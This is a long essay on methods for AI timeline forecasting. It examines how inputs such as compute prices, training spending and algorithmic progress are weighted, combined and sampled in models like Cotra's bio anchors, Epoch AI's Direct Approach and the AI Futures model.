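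Hadshar agreed that the requirement is more subjective than the trend inputs and matters more. But she replied that how much the trend inputs matter depends on which distribution a person holds. For Kokotajlo they make almost no difference, but for someone who accepts Cotra's distribution they move the median by 40 years.

The gap formula supports both of them. Each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the date by 1 ÷ R years, or about 2.9 years at Cotra's rates. Her distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, so moving from one end to the other would change the date by nearly 60 years even without any limits, which is more than any plausible error in the price trend would change it.

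The trends matter much less when the compute requirement is low. If training takes 10²⁹ FLOP, Cotra's inputs make it affordable about 7 years after 2025 and the XPT inputs about 12 years after, assuming no limits. The gap is five years, compared with 35 for the medium-horizon anchor, and about four of those five years come from the starting values. For someone who expects a low requirement, the cost of the largest run today therefore matters more than how fast that cost will grow over 25 years.

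Faster trends also make the requirement less important. At the current central rates, which add up to about one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a one-OOM error in the requirement shifts the date by one year instead of three. That holds only while the current rates last, so a very high requirement could still delay the date by decades.

Another commenter pointed out that the inputs aren't independent. Superforecasters who accepted Kokotajlo's low compute requirement would probably have forecast higher spending, since a company that thinks transformative AI is within reach has more reason to pay for it. Combining his requirement with their spending forecasts therefore produces a scenario that neither he nor they expect.

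Kokotajlo's objection is still a weak reason to neglect the trends. Work on a less important input can be more useful if it is likely to produce an answer. Researchers can measure chip prices and training costs now, but they can't yet measure how much compute a system that doesn't exist will require.

### Single values and hidden parameters

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn argues that Cotra's model is overconfident because it uses single values for the trends. He thinks the price halving time and the pace of algorithmic progress should be distributions that change over time. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes a similar case and concludes that moderate uncertainty about each parameter would make the final distribution so wide that the model might hardly narrow anyone's uncertainty about dates.

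Using a single value for an input can exclude outcomes that the forecaster considers quite possible. With a gap of 10 OOM and algorithmic progress fixed at 0.11 OOM a year, the model predicts that the gap will close in 29 years. If the forecaster instead gives a 25% probability to progress of 0.48 OOM a year, there is a 25% chance that the gap closes within 14 years.

Hobbhahn also changed several inputs, which moved the median from about 2052 to 2036. He shortened the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency to between 1.3 and 1.6 years, lengthened the doubling time for hardware from 2.5 to 2.8 years, lowered the computation the model needs relative to the brain by 1.5 orders of magnitude, and gave much less weight to the evolution and genome anchors. By the simple formula, the faster algorithmic progress accounts for roughly six of those 16 years if the gap is 10 orders of magnitude, and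 the lower computation requirement accounts for at least four. He later withdrew the hardware change because he had based it on 32-bit speeds. It was the only change that had made his dates later.

His published best guess still used single values for the trends, so he widened his personal forecast by hand. The personal forecast had a median of 2041 and a 75th percentile of 2058, compared with 2036 and 2052 for the adapted model. By December 2023 he had moved his median for general AI to 2030 or earlier, which suggests that even his widened forecast put too little probability on early dates.

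Alexander reports Nostalgebraist's criticism that a seemingly complicated model can depend on one or two parameters. Nostalgebraist thought Cotra's result mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. He had a point, given her limits on algorithmic progress and spending. If the price of compute stopped falling in 2025, algorithms could contribute 3 OOM to the medium-horizon anchor by 2100, and spending about 3.4 at its ceiling. Together they would fall well short of the 7.9 OOM required.

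Alexander answers that continued hardware progress is only one of many background assumptions, and that a model can still be useful once people accept it. He also thinks Nostalgebraist was right in general but chose the wrong parameter, since the large error was in algorithms, which he had mentioned almost as an aside. Both can be right, because a forecast can depend on an input that isn't very uncertain. Hardware progress was essential to Cotra's date, but her estimate of it was fairly accurate.

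### Changing several inputs at once

Hadshar's rankings come from changing one input at a time, which is easy to understand but misses interactions between inputs. In the simple case, using the XPT price rate alone adds 4 years to the date, and using the XPT spending rate alone adds 9. Using both adds 17, which is 4 more than the sum of their separate effects. The formula divides by the sum of the rates, so each slowdown adds more years when the other trends are already slow.

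The effect of changing one input therefore depends on the starting values of the others. If algorithms improve threefold a year, switching to the XPT spending rate delays the forecast date by about 2 years instead of 9. Hadshar's finding that spending matters most comes from a model with slow algorithmic progress and can't be applied to one that uses current rates.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis deals with this by varying everything together. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, runs the model many times with random draws, and measures how much the results vary. The variance is then divided among the inputs and their interactions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which applies the method to a different problem, describes two measures. The first-order share covers an input by itself:

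first-order share = variance of the average result for each value of the input ÷ total variance

An input's first-order share of the forecast's variance is the part that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the input's true value. Its total share also includes the variance from all its interactions with other inputs. If the two shares differ greatly, testing the input alone misrepresents its importance.

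For example, suppose the price and spending rates are each equally likely to be Cotra's or the XPT's. The gap of 10 orders of magnitude then closes in 29, 33, 38 or 46 years. Spending accounts for 74% of the variance in that time, the price of compute for 24% and their interaction for 2%. If algorithmic gains are limited as in the medium-horizon case, the interaction's share rises to about 6%, because prices and spending have to close more of the gap.

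*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to a model of AI research. Tadepalli uses the model to examine whether AI systems that help improve AI could keep progress accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers, not to forecast a date. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of random draws. Learning the rate of efficiency progress, which is algorithmic progress on a fixed set of tasks, would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all other inputs combined. The remaining 31% presumably comes from interactions between inputs.

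None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced a lasting acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates of this rate of progress differ by a factor of ten, more than for any other input. The result is further evidence that algorithmic progress deserves the most research, although it concerns a different question and relies partly on the same estimates.

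Tadepalli's model also shows why an input's range isn't always enough to judge its importance. Acceleration requires the rates of return for both efficiency and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) to be above 1. A high rate can't make up for a low one, unlike in the gap formula, where a fast trend can make up for a slow one. The capability estimate has the wider 95% interval, 0.60 to 8.22 compared with 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, but the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so it usually decided the outcome.

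The method takes little time for a compute-based forecast, since a computer can run the model thousands of times quickly. Choosing the distributions is the difficult part. *sensobol* (2021), a paper about software for this kind of analysis, points out that an input's influence depends on the distribution the analyst gives it as well as on the model.

That weakens Alexander's suggestion that a formal analysis could have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial term in Cotra's model. If she had used her own halving times of 2 to 3.5 years as the range, a gap of 10 OOM would have closed in 26 to 31 years, and the analysis would not have given a figure as low as 14. One of her sources gave a range of 13 to 36 months, which is almost three times as wide in OOM a year and wider than her disagreement with the superforecasters about either prices or spending.

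## How are judgements about several inputs combined?

Forecasters first choose a value or a range for each input, then run all the inputs through a model together. In the first step, they can combine estimates using formal weights instead of personal judgement, but these weights depend on error estimates that are often misleading. A simple average of suitable estimates usually works about as well. In the second step, sampling from the ranges represents the uncertainty better than setting every input to its high or low value at once.

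### Hadshar's best guess

In 2023, Hadshar published her view of which of Cotra's and the superforecasters' inputs were more plausible. She judged the arguments each side had given and did no independent research. She had worked with the Forecasting Research Institute since November 2022. She disclosed this as a possible source of bias and said the institute had not reviewed her view.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecaster median | Hadshar |
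|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Compute price halving time | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years |
| Largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million (2024) | $650 million |
| Spending doubling time | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 3 years |
| Halving time of compute requirements | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 to 2.3 years |

Hadshar based the starting price on a measurement instead of either forecast. Epoch AI had measured 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar for the best GPU, and she extended that figure at about 0.1 OOM a year. Her result matches a year and a half of growth, while two years would give 6.7 × 10¹⁸. This is her soundest step because a recent measurement is better evidence than an old forecast. But the measurement covers only the chips, and Grok 4's whole training run got about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a sixth of her result.

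For the price halving time, she chose 2.6 years, the most aggressive XPT figure and almost the same as Cotra's. She had no view on whether optical computing or other new hardware would make compute cheaper, and she distrusted the superforecasters because their early price forecasts were far off. However, the 2.6 years came from those early forecasts. Starting from 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar and halving prices every 2.6 years gives 4.7 × 10²¹ in 2050, three times the most aggressive XPT forecast for that year. Matching that forecast would have required a halving time of 3.1 years.

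Her $650 million is the midpoint between Cotra's conservative estimate of $300 million and her main estimate of $1 billion. Hadshar called the choice somewhat arbitrary. In a model that multiplies its inputs, the geometric mean is a more natural midpoint:

√($300 million × $1 billion) ≈ $548 million

The geometric mean, $548 million, is 1.8 times the lower value, and the upper value is 1.8 times the geometric mean. It is also closer than the ordinary midpoint, $650 million, to the $500 million that Grok 4 cost. The choice between them hardly matters here, because at Cotra's growth rates the difference amounts to about two and a half months of growth. It would matter more for a wider range, such as $10 million to $1 billion, where the ordinary midpoint is $505 million and the geometric mean is $100 million.

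Hadshar lengthened the spending doubling time to 2.5 years because she thought several of Cotra's assumptions, such as the $1 billion run in 2025 and the comparison with the Manhattan Project, were too aggressive. She said she wasn't sure how much the 2.5 years depended on them. Lowering the $1 billion figure would shorten the doubling time if the endpoint stayed the same. Spending that starts at $650 million has to double every 2.1 years, instead of every 2.3, to reach Cotra's $100 billion by 2040. The Manhattan Project comparison concerns the ceiling on spending, which Hadshar could have lowered separately.

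She also said she would basically ignore the superforecasters on spending growth. But if growth is averaged in OOM a year, her 3-year doubling time implies a weight of 24% on the superforecasters and 76% on Cotra. If the doubling times themselves are averaged, the weight on the superforecasters is only 8%. A stated weight is therefore hard to interpret without the unit. The superforecasters' near-term view was also less extreme than their 8.4-year doubling time suggests. According to a correction Kokotajlo posted, their median for 2030 was about $100 million, which implies a doubling time of about 4 years from 2024.

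Hadshar cut Cotra's halving times for algorithmic progress by 35%. Kokotajlo had pointed her to a newer study by Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI, in which compute requirements for image recognition halved every 9 months. Cotra's main source gave 13 to 16 months, so the new figure is 31% to 44% shorter. Kokotajlo also argued that benchmarks miss progress that consists of entirely new abilities. Hadshar expected this effect to be smaller than the one behind Cotra's adjustment for general tasks, but made a small allowance for it. A 35% shorter halving time means 54% faster progress, which raises the rate for the fastest anchors from 0.15 to 0.23 OOM a year, still about half of later estimates for language models.

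### What the five choices did together

With these inputs, Cotra's model gives a probability of about 53% that the compute is affordable by 2050, compared with 46% for her original inputs. The gap formula suggests why. For the medium-horizon anchor, the gap closes in about 21 years with Cotra's original inputs and about 18 with Hadshar's, if Cotra's limit on algorithmic gains stays in place. The new starting price alone brings the date forward by more than three years. The smaller budget and slower trends delay it by about two years, but faster algorithmic progress offsets most of that delay.

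Hadshar's 53% is higher than both Cotra's 46% and the superforecasters' 20% because she replaced an outdated price and used research that had appeared after both sets of forecasts. A weighted average of the two earlier figures could not have exceeded 46%, and equal weights would give 33%. Averaging existing forecasts can't update a price or add new research, so it makes sense to correct known errors before choosing any weights.

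Hadshar didn't treat 53% as her own forecast, because she had not formed a view on the training requirements distribution and thought this kind of model was very sensitive to its assumptions. She would have changed her mind if the model had put the probability of transformative AI this century near 0% or 100%, but she gave little weight to values in between. Her tie to the institute had no obvious effect on the result, since she expected Cotra to be closer on four of the five inputs.

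### Weighting two estimates of one rate

The simplest formal method gives every estimate the same weight. Inverse-variance weighting instead gives more weight to precise estimates:

weight of an estimate = (1 ÷ SE²) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ SE²) over all estimates

SE is the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary between samples. These weights give the most precise average if the estimates are independent and unbiased measurements of the same quantity.

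Epoch AI's two hardware estimates show how inverse-variance weighting can go wrong. The 2022 estimate, from 470 GPUs released over 15 years, is 0.122 OOM a year, with a 95% interval of 0.111 to 0.134. The 2026 estimate, from three years of sales, is 0.173, with a 90% interval of 0.134 to 0.220. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide and a 90% interval is 3.29, so the standard errors are about 0.006 and 0.026. The older estimate therefore gets 95% of the weight, and the combined halving time is 2.4 years. Misreading the newer interval as a 95% one would lower the older estimate's weight only to 93%.

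The bigger problem is that the formula gives the older estimate more weight for its sample size without accounting for the sample's relevance. If the 2022 estimate is based only on the 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, it becomes 0.146 OOM a year with a standard error of 0.025. Its weight drops to 52%, and the combined halving time falls to 1.9 years.

Random-effects pooling, a common method in medicine, allows for the possibility that studies measure slightly different things. It adds the variance between studies, τ², to each squared standard error before calculating the weights. For two estimates x₁ and x₂, a standard formula is:

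τ² = ((x₁ − x₂)² − SE₁² − SE₂²) ÷ 2

If the result is negative, the analyst uses zero. Here τ is about 0.03 OOM a year, larger than either standard error, so the weights move much closer together.

| Method | Weight on the 2022 estimate | OOM a year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance, 470 GPUs | 95% | 0.125 | 2.4 years |
| Random effects, 470 GPUs | 63% | 0.141 | 2.1 years |
| Inverse-variance, 26 GPUs used in AI | 52% | 0.159 | 1.9 years |
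| Equal weights, 470 GPUs | 50% | 0.148 | 2.0 years |

Random-effects pooling is the most defensible formal method here, because the two studies used different chips, number formats and periods. But two estimates are a very weak basis for calculating τ. The method also treats the difference between the studies as random, although an analyst who knows its causes can correct for some of them.

Opinion pools combine whole probability distributions instead of single estimates. A linear pool averages the probabilities that the sources give to each outcome. A logarithmic pool raises each probability to the power of its source's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to sum to one. If the two hardware estimates are treated as normal distributions and weighted equally, the linear pool gives a 90% range of 1.5 to 2.6 years for the halving time. The logarithmic pool gives 2.2 to 2.7 years,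 which excludes the newer study's central estimate of 1.7. The more confident source dominates a logarithmic pool even when the weights are equal, so a linear pool is safer when the sources may be overconfident, as several in this field have been.

Cooke's method weights experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts give percentiles for each question. The analyst scores how often the answers fall within the stated ranges and how narrow the ranges are, multiplies the two scores, and gives no weight to experts whose ranges miss the answer too often. The XPT forecasters gave percentiles, but Cotra gave single values for her trend inputs, so the analyst can't score her this way. There are also too few test questions. The actual chip price and training cost for 2024 both fell outside the superforecasters' 90% ranges, which is a bad sign,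 but two misses that partly share a cause aren't enough to set precise weights.

### When a simple average is hard to beat

Researchers who combine economic forecasts have repeatedly found that elaborate weights do no better than equal ones. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the best of the many weighting schemes they compared were often those that adapted little or not at all to past data.

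The main explanation is that estimated weights contain errors. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes simulations and an empirical study in which estimating the weights added more error than it removed when the ideal weights were nearly equal. Suppose one source's typical error is 1.5 times another's. The ideal weights are 69% and 31%, but using equal weights increases the error of the average by only 8%. An analyst who estimates the weights from ten past errors of each source would give the better source between 43% and 87% of the weight nine times out of ten.

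Past accuracy can also be a poor guide when conditions change. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites work by Hendry and Clements in which weights designed to be optimal could do worse than a simple average when every forecasting model was wrong in some way and the data underwent sudden breaks. Compute prices and training budgets have had such breaks, including the switch to tensor cores and the change in training methods that produced GPT-5.

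Different weights may still produce similar forecasts. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), the forecasts from two combinations differ meaningfully only when their weights are surprisingly far apart. For example, raising the older hardware estimate's weight from 50% to 95% slows the combined price trend by 0.023 OOM a year. With spending and algorithms at their current central rates, a gap of 5 OOM would then close only about six weeks later.

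These findings come mostly from fields where the same sources make many forecasts and learn the outcomes. They support equal weights only for estimates of roughly similar quality. If one estimate counts the wrong chips or starts from an outdated price, averaging it with others reduces the error but doesn't remove it. For the cost of the largest training run, the superforecasters' $35 million and Cotra's $1 billion have an ordinary average of $518 million, which is close to the later estimates, but a geometric mean of only $187 million. The ordinary average was close because the two errors happened to cancel, so this case gives no reason to expect it to be close again.

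### Estimates that share data

Estimates can agree because they use the same data. Epoch AI's 2022 study includes the Median Group's data, so a forecaster who averages the two groups' estimates counts many of the same chips twice.

If n equally reliable estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are worth:

effective number of estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging four independent estimates halves the standard error of a single estimate. If the correlation between them is 0.7, the four are equivalent to only 1.3 independent estimates and reduce the standard error by 12%. Nobody has measured the correlation for these studies, but the calculation shows how little a fourth estimate adds when all four draw on one database.

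A practical remedy is to average within each dataset before averaging across them. The 2022 study gives rates of 0.122 OOM a year for all GPUs, 0.146 for those used in AI and 0.102 for the best of each month. Averaging these as three separate estimates with the 2026 sales estimate and Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit estimate gives a halving time of 2.2 years. Combining the three into a single estimate first gives 2.0 years. The three datasets still overlap in the chips they describe, so even this average contains fewer than three independent estimates.

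The problem extends beyond hardware. Hadshar took her starting price and her correction to algorithmic progress from Epoch AI's researchers. In its Direct Approach model, Epoch AI used its own staff's studies of hardware, spending and algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, which they describe as consistent with an Epoch AI study. But they built their record of OpenAI's spending partly from Epoch AI's data and converted dollars to FLOP with the method of Cottier and colleagues. Their estimate is a useful check on the reasoning, but a mistake in the shared data could affect both results.

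### Inputs that affect each other

Even with good estimates of each input, a forecaster can't always choose them separately. When AI companies want more chips than manufacturers can supply, chip prices or rents rise along with spending, as happened in 2026. Nvidia's high profit margins already reduce the performance that a dollar buys, according to Epoch AI. A forecast that combines very fast growth in spending with very fast falls in price may therefore be unlikely to come true. In this case, the link between spending and price narrows the range of compute that companies could afford.

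The link between compute and algorithms does the opposite. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so slower growth in compute could also slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute available for experiments, λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving compute growth therefore also halves algorithmic progress. If the model also includes human researchers, using estimates from OpenAI, halving compute growth slows the growth of AI capabilities by about 45% instead of 50%.

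Dependence between the inputs can have a large effect on a forecast. At central rates of 0.15, 0.38 and 0.48 OOM a year for prices, spending and algorithms, a gap of 5 OOM closes in about 5 years. If spending growth halves and nothing else changes, it closes in 6.1 years. If algorithmic progress also slows in proportion to the growth in physical compute, it closes in 7.7 years. Treating the inputs as independent would therefore miss more than half of the delay. Like the delays that Whitfill and colleagues forecast, this result depends on compute being the main constraint on research.

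### Stacked percentiles

Forecasters often describe their uncertainty by running a model once with every input at its high end and once with every input at its low end. The resulting range is too wide when the inputs vary independently.

Suppose three independent inputs add up to the result, and each follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, σ. The 95th percentile of each is 1.645σ above its mean, so setting all three there raises the sum by 4.94σ. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × σ, or 1.73σ, because high values of one input often coincide with low values of another. The sum is therefore 2.85 of its own standard deviations above its mean. The range from the sum of the 5th percentiles to the sum of the 95th percentiles covers 99.6% of outcomes, not 90%. To get a 90% range for the sum, an analyst would set all three inputs to about their 17th percentiles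 for the low end and their 83rd percentiles for the high end.

Hadshar's comparison of the XPT with Cotra's model sets every input to its "most aggressive" or "most conservative" value at once. This can make the output's range too wide, even though the XPT's 90% ranges are reasonable for the separate inputs. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 is 32% with the aggressive values, 7% with the conservative values and 20% with the medians. If the inputs were independent and equally uncertain, and the output changed in proportion to them, its 90% range would be only about 12% to 27%. This is an approximation, because the output changes only roughly in proportion to the inputs.

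Stacking exaggerates the range less when the inputs are positively correlated or when one input causes most of the uncertainty. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the same three-input range covers about 96% of outcomes, and with perfect correlation it covers exactly 90%. For the gap of 5 OOM and the current ranges for prices, spending and algorithms, stacking gives 2.9 to 6.8 years, while combining independent errors gives roughly 3.2 to 6.0 years. Algorithmic progress accounts for most of the uncertainty on the fast side, so errors in the other inputs can offset little of it.

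A narrower range for the XPT output would not necessarily be a better forecast. The input ranges were too narrow for 2024, so stacking them accidentally offset some of the forecasters' overconfidence. It is better to widen each input range explicitly and then combine the inputs correctly.

Analysts also need to convert ranges to the same confidence level before comparing them. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* lists 90% ranges from the XPT beside Epoch AI's 80% ranges, and warns that they are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's 80% range for algorithmic progress was 0.21 to 0.65 OOM a year, which lies entirely above the superforecasters' range of 0.09 to 0.20. Assuming a normal distribution, Epoch AI's 90% range would be about 0.15 to 0.71, which overlaps with the superforecasters' range.

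### Sampling from the ranges

A computer can combine uncertain inputs without stacking them. The method, called Monte Carlo simulation, works as follows.

1. Give each input a probability distribution, and specify which inputs tend to rise or fall together.
2. Draw one value for each input and calculate the year when the affordable compute reaches the requirement.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of draws that reach the requirement by a given year is the forecast probability for that year.

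The Direct Approach model works this way. In Epoch AI's published specification, annual growth in spending follows a normal distribution with a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 22.3 percentage points. For algorithmic progress, the model multiplies a rate measured in computer vision by a separate factor for how well that progress carries over to transformative AI. The factor has a median of 0.66, so a typical draw slows the vision trend by about a third, but some draws speed it up. Cotra made the same kind of adjustment with a single number.

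The limits are uncertain too. The largest possible algorithmic gain has a median of about 5 OOM and an 80% range of roughly 2 to 12. Spending and algorithmic gains approach their limits gradually, according to this formula:

limited value = L × (1 − e^(−v/L))

Here v is the value without a limit and L is the limit. When v equals L, the limited value is 63% of L, so growth slows well before it stops. The limits vary between draws, so the results include cases in which algorithms soon stop improving and cases in which they improve for decades. A model with one fixed limit would exclude one of these possibilities.

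Epoch AI specifies no correlations between the inputs, so a draw can combine fast growth in compute with slow algorithmic progress as easily as with fast progress. If the two rates are positively correlated, the model's range of dates is too narrow.

Sampling doesn't correct poor inputs either. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its 80% range for spending growth from 34–91% to 146–246% a year and also revised its range for algorithmic progress. The current version of the model has a median date of 2029, compared with 2036 when Hadshar ran an earlier version, but other changes to the model also contributed to the difference. Epoch AI based the higher spending range on the trend for all significant systems instead of the trend for the largest runs. That is the wrong sample for estimating the cost of the largest run, but the new range happens to be much closer to later measurements of frontier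 spending.

The published appendix still contains the old ranges for spending and algorithms. Its formula for specialised hardware also uses a maximum, but the text describes a cap, which requires a minimum. Anyone who rebuilt the model from the appendix alone would get different results. Readers should check that a simulation uses the distributions its makers describe.

Random sampling adds some error, but more draws reduce it. If the true probability is 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 draws and 0.5 with 10,000. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports using 10,000 draws for Davidson's model. Epoch AI also published a second set of results with a more aggressive distribution for the training requirement, which helps readers who disagree mainly about that requirement. Hadshar ran the Direct Approach model about 50 times and got three results after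 2100, which she excluded as a probable glitch after consulting Epoch AI.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a more elaborate simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. It estimates when AI could fully automate coding and then how quickly AI might improve itself. It extends the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, instead of deriving the compute requirement from the brain. Only some of its parameters come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

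Unlike the Direct Approach model, this one includes correlations between some parameters, such as the rates at which AI gets better at coding and at choosing research directions. AI improves itself at least as explosively as in the group's previous model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those in which superhuman coders arrive as early as 2027. The correlations explain part of this difference, and the rest comes from parameters that speed up both stages.

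The forecasters then adjust the output by hand. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of training data, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from 2029 to 2030. These adjustments are subjective, but readers can easily judge them when the forecaster publishes both the model's result and the reasons for changing it. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the previous model's output, from December 2028 to 2030, and later thought the adjusted date looked more accurate.

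More detail can make a simulation harder to check. METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems, presents an 8-parameter alternative to the 33-parameter AI Futures model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR reports that changing a single parameter could move the AI Futures date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The parameter describes whether each doubling of task length becomes easier or harder than the last, and METR doubts that task length is defined well enough to determine the parameter's value.

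The choice of equations can matter as much as any parameter. The AI Futures Project's new model puts the median date for superhuman coders five years later than one version of its previous model did, mainly because it represents the automation of research differently. Part of that change came from fixing a bug. The new model gives a 9% chance that superhuman coders will arrive before the old median date. Drawing more samples from the old model could not have revealed the problem, because every sample used the same faulty equations.
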